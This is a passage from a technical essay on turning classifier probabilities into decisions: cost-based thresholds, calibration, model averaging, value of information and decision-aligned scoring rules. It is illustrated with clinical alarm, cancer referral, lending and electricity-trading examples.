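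A calibrated classifier can have the same problem. Suppose each sensor produces half of all readings. Readings as high as 3.5 come mostly from the noisy sensor, and about 11% of all patients with that reading are in danger. A classifier that received only the reading and reported 11% would be perfectly calibrated, but 11% is not the true rate for either sensor's patients. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) makes the general point that calibrated outputs allow the best decisions that can be made from those outputs, but the original inputs may allow better ones. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows how to estimate how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same stated probability.

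In this example, that variation raises the cost considerably. Among 1,000 patients with a reading of 3.5, about 76 readings come from the better sensor and 924 from the noisy one. Raising the alarm for everyone produces 891 false alarms and costs about 8,900. Raising no alarms misses 109 events and costs about 9,800. Raising the alarm only for the better sensor's patients costs about 3,200. Compared with raising it for everyone, this avoids 889 false alarms but misses 36 events, or one for every 25 false alarms avoided. A hospital that thought a missed event was 30 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore be right to raise the alarm for everyone at this reading.

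More noise can raise or lower the best cut-off. High true values are rare, so a high reading from a noisy sensor is probably an error, which favours waiting for a higher one. But missed events are costly, which favours raising the alarm before the reading reaches 3. With these numbers, the cost of missed events matters more when the noise is below about 0.47, so the cut-off is below 3. Above that noise level, the rarity of high values matters more, so the cut-off is above 3.

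Ignoring how rare the event is can therefore lead to the wrong decision. JCGM (2012), an international guide to measurement, covers the case where so little is known in advance that the reading is the best estimate. For the noisy sensor, that assumption would give a cut-off of 3 − 1.28, or 1.72, and 11% of readings would set off the alarm, compared with 0.15% at the cut-off of 4.19.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, describe a similar problem in factories. Engineers approve a production process if an index of its precision, estimated from a sample of parts, reaches a target. A process whose true index is exactly on the target passes about half the time. Jiang and Yang instead calculate the probability that the true index is below the target, using the estimate's distance from the target divided by its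 standard error. Suppose two processes score 0.1 above the target, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.15. The probabilities that their true indices are below the target are 2% and 25%, so a factory that allows at most 10% would approve only the more thoroughly measured process.

Satellite operators have to judge close approaches between objects whose positions are uncertain. NASA (2018) wrote in training slides that "not all small miss distance events are alike". *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) describes the probability of collision as the main measure specialists now use. NASA still used predicted distances to filter the initial data because there would otherwise have been too much to process.

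The hospital could use two cut-offs, one per sensor, which works well when there are only two known noise levels. If the noise changes from minute to minute as patients move, the hospital would need a cut-off for every noise level, and finding them all amounts to working out the probabilities.

### Changing costs, more actions and more classes

Uncertainty that varies between inputs is the clearest reason to work out a predictive distribution. It also helps when costs vary between cases. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a genuine one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

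(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. The bank can calculate it for any amount if the probabilities are calibrated. If the score only ranked payments, the bank would have to tune a separate threshold for each range of amounts, and some ranges might contain few past frauds.

Costs also change over time. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of glucose monitoring in children with diabetes, recommends setting alarms for each person and even varying them with the time of day, exercise or illness. Wynants and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists for specialists are long, because they delay patients who need care.

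Adding a third action also changes the thresholds. Suppose doctors can also choose a milder treatment, which costs 3 if the patient is well and 20 if the patient has the condition. Its expected cost is 3 + 17p. Doing nothing is now best below a probability of 0.04, the milder treatment between 0.04 and 0.26, and the full alarm above 0.26. These two thresholds replace the old one of 0.1. Passing the case to a person can be included in the same way, as an action with its own cost. A third action is a weaker reason to use probabilities than varying costs are, because a score that ranks patients correctly could still choose the right action with two tuned cut-offs.

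With more than two classes, one score may not be enough, however it is tuned. For example, a drug that dissolves blood clots helps if a patient's stroke comes from a clot but is dangerous if it comes from a bleed. Suppose giving the drug costs 0 for a clot, 90 for a bleed and 10 if there is no stroke, while withholding it costs 50 for a clot and 0 otherwise.

| Patient | Clot | Bleed | No stroke | Cost of giving drug | Cost of withholding | Better choice |
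|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.5 | 27.5 | Give |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 31.0 | 15.0 | Withhold |
| C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 8.6 | 15.0 | Give |

A and B have the same probability of stroke, and B and C have the same probability of a clot, but the right decisions differ within each pair, so neither probability is enough on its own. Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found that weighting the classes by their costs works for two classes but often not for more, because the costs may be inconsistent with any single set of weights.

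In all these cases, the predictive distribution is enough to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Simeone shows that once a decision-maker with this goal has the correct probabilities for an input, the input itself adds nothing useful. Someone who instead wants the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%, needs only a well-chosen prediction set rather than the full distribution. A prediction set is a list of classes built to contain the true one with that probability. The decision-maker then picks the action whose worst result within the list is least bad.

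### Who sets the costs

Someone has to choose the costs, which data on past patients can't determine. Every threshold implies a ratio of costs, even if nobody has stated one. The JCGM guide calls such limits "business or policy decisions". In one of its examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h before issuing a ticket. Their radar has a 2% error, so they need a reading of about 107 km/h. By the expected-cost rule, this treats a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go. The San Diego hospital's target of catching 80% of sepsis cases also implies a ratio, though a much less obvious one.

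In England, the public body NICE sets some of these thresholds for the health service. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, advises family doctors on whom to refer urgently. It generally recommends referral when at least 3% of patients with the same symptoms turn out to have cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline used a threshold below 5%. By the formula, a 3% threshold means that the benefit of referring one patient with cancer outweighs the cost of about 32 unnecessary referrals, compared with 19 at 5%. NICE accepted a lower threshold for children but did not specify a figure, and it did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can easily order, such as chest X-rays.

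The committee weighed clinical and financial costs but chose 3% by consensus, and NICE later defended the approach as pragmatic. *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an opinion article for doctors in Pulse, complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for the figure. It also objected to basing risk estimates on simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated assessments were possible.

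Patients may disagree with both doctors and committees, and Wynants and colleagues think the patients' views should ultimately count for more. They suggest asking how many unnecessary operations a person would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 6%, while a more cautious person might choose 1%. If people can't agree on a ratio, developers can report results for several, as the kidney study did with seven between 0.1 and 9. Some common scores for probability forecasts similarly average over many possible costs.

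Small mistakes in the costs often matter little, because the patients whose treatment changes are those for whom the two actions cost almost the same. The ovarian tumour model gives a sense of scale. Wynants and colleagues report its sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds in data where 41% of the tumours were malignant. Combined with their costs, these figures give the following results for 1,000 patients, counting 80 for each missed cancer and 5 for each unnecessary operation:

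| Threshold | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (nearly everyone) | 0 | 590 | 2,950 |
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 1,810 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 1,870 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 4,380 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 8,170 |

Someone who valued a found cancer at 9 unnecessary operations instead of 16 would use a threshold of 10% instead of 6%, which makes almost no difference to the expected cost. A threshold of 50% has more than four times the expected cost of 6%, and nearly three times that of operating on everyone, although the model separates benign from malignant tumours very well. Even the threshold with the fewest errors has a higher expected cost than using no model.

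Omitting a cost from the table can lead to worse decisions than getting one slightly wrong. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a tool that predicts which intensive care patients with brain injuries or other neurological illnesses will die in hospital. In external testing, nearly 70% of the patients it labelled high-risk survived to discharge. The cost of these errors might be small if the label only prompted closer monitoring, but doctors who believed it might give up on a patient too early. The standard analysis of the model's benefits did not count that harm, so the researchers warned against using the high-risk threshold to limit treatment or withdraw life support.

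## When averaging over plausible models changes the decision

The expected-cost rule requires a probability, which the examples so far have mostly taken as known. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should average the predictions of all plausible models, weighting each model by its probability given the data. Averaging can change the decision, and when a missed event is worse than a false alarm, the change is usually an extra alarm.

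### Why averaging pulls probabilities towards one half

Suppose three equally plausible models give a patient raw scores of −6, −3 and 0. The squashing function turns these into probabilities of 0.002, 0.047 and 0.5, which average 0.18, almost four times the middle model's figure. The function is nearly flat at very low scores and steep near zero, so lowering a score of −3 by three points reduces the probability by only 0.045, while raising it by three points adds 0.45. Averaging has the opposite effect at high scores, where scores of 0, 3 and 6 give an average probability of 0.82, compared with the middle model's 0.95.

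Averaging the scores before converting them to probabilities changes the result. The raw scores −6, −3 and 0 average to −3, which converts to a probability of 0.047, the same as if all three models had scored −3.

A network has far too many plausible settings to list. MacKay's shortcut treats the raw score as normally distributed, with the trained network's score a as its mean and a variance of s², which measures model disagreement. The averaged probability is then roughly

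P(danger | x) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = a / √(1 + πs²/8).

If s² is zero, m equals a and the probability doesn't change. As s² grows, m shrinks towards 0 and the probability moves towards 0.5. With s² = 9, the square root is 2.13, so a score of +3 shrinks to 1.41 and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80, while a score of −3 shrinks to −1.41 and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Calculating the averages numerically gives 0.806 and 0.194, which are close to the shortcut's values.

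### Which decisions change

The formula divides the score by a positive number, so a score above 0 stays above 0 and a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. MacKay remarked that averaging therefore leaves a yes/no decision unchanged unless one kind of error is worse than the other. In tests on small networks, the averaged outputs still gave better predictions than those of the single best setting.

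With unequal costs, the threshold moves away from 0.5 and decisions can change in either direction:

| Raw score | Trained model | Average, s² = 9 | Alarm threshold | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.9 | Cancels the alarm |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1 | Adds an alarm |

A threshold of 0.9 suits a system in which a false alarm costs nine times as much as a missed event, such as one that halts a factory line over minor faults. The threshold of 0.1 comes from the costs used throughout, 90 for a missed event and 10 for a false alarm. For the patient with a score of −3, the expected cost under the trained model is 4.3 for silence and 9.5 for an alarm. Under the average over plausible models, it is 17.6 for silence and 8.0 for an alarm.

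The formula also shows how far the trained model's own probability would have to go before the average crossed the threshold:

| s² | Equivalent of a 0.1 threshold | Equivalent of a 0.9 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Under this formula, averaging can add alarms but not remove them when the threshold is below 0.5, and the reverse is true above 0.5. Medical thresholds are usually far below 0.5, so a hospital that switched to averaged probabilities to reduce false alarms could get more of them.

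Whether averaging improves decisions depends on how accurate s² is. Suppose a trained model gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% risk of sepsis, with s² = 9. Averaging raises the risk to 14%, so all 1,000 set off the alarm. If 14% is correct, about 138 of them have sepsis, and the false alarms produce a loss of about 8,600, compared with 12,400 if no alarm sounds. If 2% is correct, the false alarms produce a loss of 9,800, compared with 1,800 if no alarm sounds. In this example, exaggerating the uncertainty adds 8,000 to the loss, more than the roughly 3,800 added by ignoring it.

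Overconfidence has the opposite effect. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from osteoarthritis screening, where a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a risk of one-third. Patients with a true risk of 40% should be flagged, but an overconfident model that triples their log-odds estimates their risk at 22.9% and misses them.

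Averaging lowered the estimated risk for Riley and colleagues' prostate cancer patient from 0.051 to 0.047, which seems to contradict the rule because his threshold was only 0.05. MacKay's formula assumes that the plausible models are spread evenly around the trained one, but here the refitted models' median was 0.043, well below the original model's score. The average was still higher than that median, as the shape of the curve would suggest.

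### How programs compute the average

Programs commonly approximate a neural network's average in one of three ways:

- **Ensembles.** Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the probabilities. Five networks take about five times as much computing as one, both to train and to run.
- **Dropout sampling.** Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, originally to stop the network from relying too heavily on any of them. If it stays on after training, the same input gives a slightly different probability on each run, and the program averages many runs. This needs only one trained network.
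- **Laplace approximations.** After ordinary training, a program measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where the fit barely changes, the data leave a wide range of values plausible. The program summarises these ranges as a normal distribution, which gives an s² for each new input to use in MacKay's formula.

The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) automates such conversions, for example by duplicating an existing model to make an ensemble or by inserting layers that behave randomly.

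The three methods cover different sets of models, so they can give different uncertainty estimates for the same prediction, and all of them can be wrong on unfamiliar data. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) note in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that even an exact average over models is not guaranteed to approach the true probabilities, although it often works well for neural networks. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) proves that acting on the average gives the lowest expected loss, assuming that the set of models and their weights correctly describe how the data arose.

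### A test on heart attack patients

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, tested whether averaging improves treatment decisions. They used a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 patients, fitted a model to each sample and tried it on the remaining patients. They then compared the net benefit of using the fitted model's own risks with that of using averaged risks, at treatment thresholds of 2%, 5% and 10%. Net benefit counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty, set by the threshold, for each unnecessary treatment.

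Averaging had the higher net benefit in every comparison, though in one the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains were largest for small samples and much smaller with 1,000 patients. At the 2% threshold, an averaged model built from 250 patients did as well as an ordinary model built from 295 to 520 patients, depending on the method of fitting. The simplest ordinary model built from 250 patients was worse than treating everyone, but averaging made it slightly better than treating everyone. MacKay's formula performed almost identically to a near-exact calculation.

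In simulated populations, averaging helped at low thresholds but did slightly worse than the ordinary model at the highest ones. Only 5% to 30% of people had the event, so pulling risks towards 0.5 mostly raised them, and the averaged models overstated the overall risk by roughly 5% when data were scarce. This probably explains the worse results at high thresholds, where unnecessary treatment is penalised more heavily.

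The decision can also depend on the model's prior, which is the set of assumptions made before seeing the data about how strongly each measurement affects the risk. Sadatsafavi and Riley used data on 500 patients to fit several versions of the model with different priors, and compared the results for a 61-year-old patient they call Sam. A plausible treatment threshold is a 4% risk of death. Under two of the priors, averaging raised Sam's estimated risk from 3.6% to 4.0%, which is right at the threshold. Changing the prior moved the averaged risk over a wider range, from 3.6% to 4.8%.

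### Towards one half or towards the base rate?

When the models disagree completely about an input, MacKay's formula gives a probability near 0.5. If 3% of patients have sepsis, one could argue that the probability should be near the base rate of 0.03. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, every very unfamiliar patient sets off the alarm if the probability is near 0.5, and none does if it is near 0.03.

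A theorem by Arora, Merugu and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance*, favours the base rate. They assume that the true rates in different groups of cases vary around an overall rate. If the training data contain n cases like the new one, the best estimate of the true rate is

(n × observed rate + k × base rate) / (n + k),

where k is larger when the groups' true rates lie closer together.

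If k is 20, the base rate is 3%, and 2 of the 10 training patients most like the new one had sepsis, the observed rate is 20%, but the formula gives (2 + 0.6)/30, or 8.7%, which is too low for an alarm. MacKay's formula would instead raise the estimate for the same ten patients from 20% to about 22%. With 1,000 similar patients instead of 10, both methods would give about 20%.

MacKay's formula accounts for the spread of plausible scores around a given centre, while Arora and colleagues' formula uses what is known about the whole population to determine where that centre should be. A full calculation does both, and its result depends on the prior. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe one common prior that shrinks every part of the model, including the constant that sets the average risk, so predictions move towards 0.5. Another prior can shrink only the effects of the individual measurements, so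 a patient's predicted risk moves towards the average instead.

Far outside the training range, the averaged probability may level off at a value other than 0.5 or the base rate. In a model whose score is linear in the input, moving the input further out increases a and s together, so m levels off at about 1.6 × a/s. The probability of danger then approaches 0.83 if a equals s, and 0.99 if a is three times s. So the confidence of Kristiadi and colleagues' averaged network can have a limit below 1 and still be very high.

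Kang and colleagues found that the predictions of image and text networks often drift towards the training average on unfamiliar inputs, without being trained to. They used this tendency to make a network decline to answer on such inputs. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible response, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. With ten equally common classes, a guess that ignores the input earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average rewards will decline. An alarm system could similarly fall back on whichever action has the lowest expected loss for an average patient.

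However, the sepsis rate among all patients may be a poor estimate of the risk for a patient with unfamiliar readings. Some unfamiliar readings come from loose cables, and others come from patients who are far sicker than anyone in the training data. A hospital would get a better estimate by checking how many of its past patients with unfamiliar readings had sepsis. If 30 out of 200 did, the estimated risk would be 15%, which would justify an alarm.

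### Two patients with the same average

Suppose Anna and Ben both have an averaged sepsis risk of 8%. For Anna, every plausible model gives a risk between 7% and 9%. For Ben, four-fifths of the models give 1% and the rest give 36%. *Effective sample size* (2023) suggests describing this difference by the number of similar patients each prediction is effectively based on, which is p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the predicted risk, where p is the averaged risk. If the standard deviation of Anna's risk is one percentage point, her prediction is based on about 740 patients, while Ben's is based on about four.

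Should the alarm treat them differently? The argument that it should not goes as follows:

1. The system must choose now between an alarm and silence, with no chance to learn more first.
2. The cost depends only on the action and on whether the patient has sepsis. Silence costs 90 if the patient has it, however confident the models were.
3. The hospital wants the lowest expected cost.
4. The 8% is the right average for both patients.
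5. If a model's probability is p, silence has an expected cost of 90p and an alarm has one of 10(1 − p). Both are straight lines in p, so averaging the costs over the models gives the same result as working out the cost at the average p.

| | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Ben, if his risk is 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| Ben, if his risk is 36% | 32.4 | 6.4 |
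| Ben, average | 7.2 | 9.2 |

The system should stay silent for both. Sadatsafavi and Riley give essentially this argument for basing treatment on the averaged risk. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, makes the same point about a single bet on a coin of unknown bias. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) argues more generally that ordinary probabilities can always replace probabilities about probabilities.

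Many people would still hesitate over Ben. Pearl discusses Spiegelhalter's example of a patient who arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have stomach cancer. A doctor may not want to decide on that figure alone. But if the estimate is still 10% after many questions, the doctor may reasonably order an endoscopy, because further questions would no longer change it. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The refusal makes the doctor no more confident in the 10%, but by the argument above the doctor should now act on it, because waiting would bring no new information.

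Barreñada and colleagues take a compatible view of their 59,400 ovarian tumour models. They think a model that benefits patients overall is worth using, even if an equally useful model would recommend different treatment for some patients. They also want doctors to discuss this uncertainty with their patients.

### When the spread matters

Each of the first four premises can fail. The first fails if a further test is available. Suppose a test could show which model is right about Ben. It would have an 80% chance of showing a risk of 1%, and the system would then stay silent at an expected cost of 0.9. Otherwise it would show a risk of 36%, and the system would raise the alarm at an expected cost of 6.4. The average expected cost would be 2.0, compared with 7.2 without the test, so the test is worth having if it costs less than 5.2. It is worth nothing for Anna, because silence has the lower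 expected cost under all of her models.

A different test that detected sepsis itself without error would be worth 7.2 for either patient. The spread in predictions matters only when they fall on both sides of the threshold and a test can settle which is right. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies similar reasoning to whole models to estimate how much benefit patients lose because a model was developed from a limited sample.

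Using the same model on many patients can also act as a test. If 1,000 patients resemble Anna, about 80 will have sepsis. If 1,000 resemble Ben and the same models are right about all of them, either about 10 or about 360 will have it. The hospital would know which after a few dozen patients. Until then, not raising alarms risks missing far more cases than the average suggests, and a hospital might reasonably count 360 missed cases as more than 36 times as bad as 10. In that case the total harm is no longer the sum of the harms to individual patients, and the second premise fails.

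The third premise fails if the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones with the same average. Hofman and colleagues' software offers worst-case rules as well as averaging. Under a worst-case rule, the system calculates each action's loss under the plausible model least favourable to that action, then picks the action with the smaller loss. For Ben, the loss could reach 32.4 with silence and 9.9 with an alarm, so the system raises the alarm. For Anna, the figures are 8.1 and 9.3, so it stays silent.

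This protects Ben from the worst outcome but raises his expected cost from 7.2 to 9.2. It also allows a single extreme model to trigger the alarm. If one model in a thousand estimated Ben's risk at 36% and the rest estimated it at 1%, the rule would still raise the alarm, although his averaged risk would be barely above 1%. A hospital that wants more protection against missed events could instead assign a higher cost to missed events, which would treat Anna and Ben alike.

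### When equal scores mean different risks

The fourth premise fails when scores are biased, and the bias may depend on how uncertain the model is. Arora and colleagues tested this on two advertising datasets, Criteo and Avazu, and on data about a rare customer action in an online shop. They used a posterior network, which outputs both a score and a measure of uncertainty. They removed many of the negative cases from the training data, as developers often do when the event is rare, and this made the scores too high.

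Among Criteo cases with the same score, the share of true positives varied with the uncertainty. Sometimes a group with higher scores was even positive less often. One group at the 98.4th percentile of scores, with low uncertainty, was positive 91% of the time, compared with 87% for a group at the 99.6th percentile with high uncertainty. A single cut-off chosen to make 90% of alarms correct flagged the second group and left out the first.

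The researchers then divided the cases into three levels of uncertainty and chose a separate cut-off for each. They measured how much this raised sensitivity at a required positive predictive value. They also repeated the test with networks that used dropout sampling.

| Data | Required positive predictive value | Posterior network: one cut-off → three | Dropout network: one cut-off → three |
|---|---|---|---|
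| Criteo | 90% | 2.2% → 2.7% | 4.2% → 4.3% |
| Avazu | 70% | 1.9% → 2.7% | 1.3% → 1.9% |
| Online shop | 70% | 17.6% → 22.3% | 22.8% → 23.7% |

For the posterior network, these are relative gains of about 22% to 42%, but in the advertising data they amount to less than one extra event caught per hundred. The gains also shrink quickly when a smaller share of alarms has to be correct. When the requirement was 60% on the Criteo data, sensitivity rose from 46.6% to 46.9%. The study did not test positive predictive values of 20% or less, which are typical of sepsis alarms.

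The true rate did not always fall as uncertainty rose. When the method had to use a higher cut-off at each higher level of uncertainty, it lost its whole advantage on the Avazu data. An existing method for medical images, which implicitly assumes that the true rate rises with uncertainty, did worse than a single cut-off on all three datasets. Developers therefore have to learn from past cases how the true rate varies with uncertainty, and dividing those cases too finely makes the cut-offs unreliable.

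Another method recalibrated the scores separately within each level of uncertainty, then applied one threshold to the corrected probabilities. It did almost as well as three separate thresholds, with sensitivities of 2.7%, 2.7% and 21.6%. This fits the argument about Anna and Ben that once the probabilities are right, the spread has no further use in a one-off decision.

The choice of network sometimes mattered more than the use of uncertainty. On Criteo, the dropout network with a single cut-off caught 4.2% of events, compared with 2.7% for the posterior network with three cut-offs. On the online shop's data, the figures were 22.8% and 22.3%. The posterior network with three cut-offs was clearly ahead only on Avazu.

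## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

Averaging over models affects an alarm only through the probability it produces, so the decision is only as good as that probability. Nobody can check a risk of 20% for a single patient, who either has sepsis or doesn't. A hospital can only check calibration, which concerns groups of patients. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every probability p that it produces,

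P(event | stated probability = p) = p.

With more than two classes, the full definition requires that, among all inputs given the same set of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as its probability in that set. Simeone points out that this is impractical to check with more than a few classes because there are too many possible sets.

### What calibration guarantees

Calibration makes the expected-cost rule the best policy among all those that see only the classifier's output. Simeone proves this in general. For an alarm with costs of 90 and 10, the argument runs as follows:

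1. Group the patients by their stated probability. A policy that sees nothing else cannot tell patients in the same group apart.
2. In the group with probability p, calibration means that a share p of the patients have the event. Silence therefore costs 90p per patient on average, and an alarm costs 10(1 − p).
3. The expected-cost rule picks the cheaper action in each group.
4. The total cost is the sum over the groups, so no other policy based on the same output can have a lower total.

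Step 2 also lets the hospital forecast the cost of its errors from the probabilities alone, before it knows any outcomes.

The guarantee covers only what can be done with the output, which may not be much. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and their measurements single out 100 patients of whom 20 have it. Four models give the two groups different probabilities:

| Model | Risk for the 100 (20 have sepsis) | Risk for the other 900 (10 have sepsis) | Alarms | Actual cost | Cost forecast from the model's own probabilities |
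|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated and informative | 20% | 1.1% | 100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| B: base rate for everyone | 3% | 3% | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| C: too low | 8% | 1.1% | 0 | 2,700 | 1,620 |
| D: too high | 32% | 1.1% | 100 | 1,700 | 1,580 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated but never raises an alarm, so the hospital would do just as well with no model. Simeone uses the same kind of predictor to show that calibration is different from accuracy. Model C separates the patients as well as model A does, but its predicted probability of 8% is below the alarm threshold of 10%, so its expected loss is the same as model B's. That loss also appears lower than model A's when calculated from model C's own probabilities. Model D is miscalibrated by the same 12 percentage points in the other direction, but this does no harm.

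### What common scores reveal about decisions

A hospital that has settled on costs of 90 and 10 can compare models by adding up the costs on past patients, as in the table. Researchers who develop a method for many uses don't know the costs, so they rely on general-purpose scores. Four are common:

- **Accuracy** is the share of cases in which the most probable class is the true one.
- **Expected calibration error** sorts cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps.
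- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
- **The log score** is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what actually happened.

Lower is better for all of them except accuracy. The four models score as follows:

| Model | Actual cost | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
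|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,700 | 97% | 0 | 0.0259 | 0.105 |
| B | 2,700 | 97% | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.135 |
| C | 2,700 | 97% | 0.012 | 0.0273 | 0.112 |
| D | 1,700 | 97% | 0.012 | 0.0273 | 0.109 |

All four models have the same accuracy because none of them gives anyone a risk above 50%. Expected calibration error ranks the useless model B equal to model A and ahead of model D. The Brier score does not distinguish C from D, and the log score barely does, although C costs 1,000 more than D.

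Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, explain these results by asking which costs each score implies. Let c be the alarm threshold, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a missed event costs 1 − c. Now add up the costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight of 2. A patient who has the event gets no alarm at any threshold above p, and a patient who doesn't have it gets a false alarm at every threshold below p. The totals are

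event present: ∫ from p to 1 of 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²

event absent: ∫ from 0 to p of 2c dc = p².

These are the two terms of the Brier score, as statisticians already knew. The Brier score therefore treats all cost ratios as equally likely. Half of its weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which suit only users who think a false alarm is worse than a missed event. Model C leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 8% and 20%, and model D at thresholds between 20% and 32%. The Brier score counts these ranges equally, but only the first matters to a hospital with a threshold of 10%.

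The log score weights each decision threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. At those extremes, one kind of error does almost no harm compared with the other, so the user hardly needs a model. Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of 0.5.

No weighting of decision losses reproduces the expected calibration error. The total loss from a set of decisions is a sum over patients, so the effect of changing one patient's probability doesn't depend on the other patients' probabilities. With calibration error it can, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low in the same bin. Simeone adds that the result depends on the number and width of the bins, which are arbitrary. An alternative without bins is to order the cases by stated probability and plot the running difference between predicted and observed events.

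### Testing the scores against real costs

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights openly to suit the likely uses. For yes/no decisions, they use weights that peak at a threshold of 0.1. About 90% of the weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364, which covers users who think a missed event is between 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. With these weights, model C's error counts about 2.5 times as much as model D's.

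To test the proposal, they trained ten types of classifier on five public datasets. They ranked the ten by each score and by the cost of the resulting decisions, then measured how well the rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the median results over 100 repeats:

| Dataset | Proposed score | Log score | Brier score | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
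|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Ionosphere | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Mushroom | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Sonar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The proposed score had an advantage because the researchers drew the test costs from the same weights that define it. Even so, the log and Brier scores were not far behind, with average agreement of 0.61 and 0.58, against 0.71 for the proposed score. The weak average for expected calibration error, 0.39, is more informative. It means that, if there are no ties, choosing between two classifiers by calibration error would pick the one with the higher cost about three times in ten. When the researchers moved the peak of the test costs as far as 0.9, the proposed score's agreement weakened but was still among the best.

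The case studies used costs from real markets. In one, a Belgian wind farm had to decide each day how much electricity to offer for each hour of the next day, or make no offer if the forecast was too uncertain. The researchers trained ten forecasting models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated what each would have earned in December. Median agreement (τ) with the ranking by earnings was 0.16 for each of two versions of the proposed score, adapted to forecasts of quantities. It was −0.16 for the log score and −0.24 for expected calibration error, so models that looked better on those two measures tended to earn less. The middle 90% of results ran from −0.16 to 0.38 for one version of the proposed score and from −0.11 to 0.42 for the other, although Schneider and colleagues call the agreement stable. One month of trading is too little to show that either version would help the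 operator choose a model.

Lending provides somewhat stronger evidence. In two sets of credit applications, the lender lost 75% of the amount lent when a loan went unpaid and missed out on the profit when it refused a good customer, so each customer had a different threshold. The proposed score for yes/no decisions matched the financial ranking best, although the real thresholds in one dataset were quite unlike those assumed in the score. In a third test, on choosing which personal loans to fund from a fixed budget, the score designed for such selections came second.

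Choosing the weights openly also lets people pick weights that favour a particular model. Schneider and colleagues recommend publishing the weights, trying alternatives, and reporting the conventional scores alongside.

### Scores for classifiers that can decline to answer

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, apply the same principle to classifiers that can pass a case on. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and γ for passing the case on, the best policy is to pass it on when the probability of error is above γ. The score adds up the resulting penalties over the possible values of γ, with weights proportional to γ^(n − 1). Setting n to 0 gives the most weight to users with a low penalty for passing cases on, and penalizes confident errors very heavily.

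With two classes and equally bad errors, setting n to 1 gives exactly four times the Brier score, so this version shares the Brier score's drawback for a hospital where missed events are worse than false alarms. The method can weight some errors more heavily than others, but the experiments weighted them all equally.

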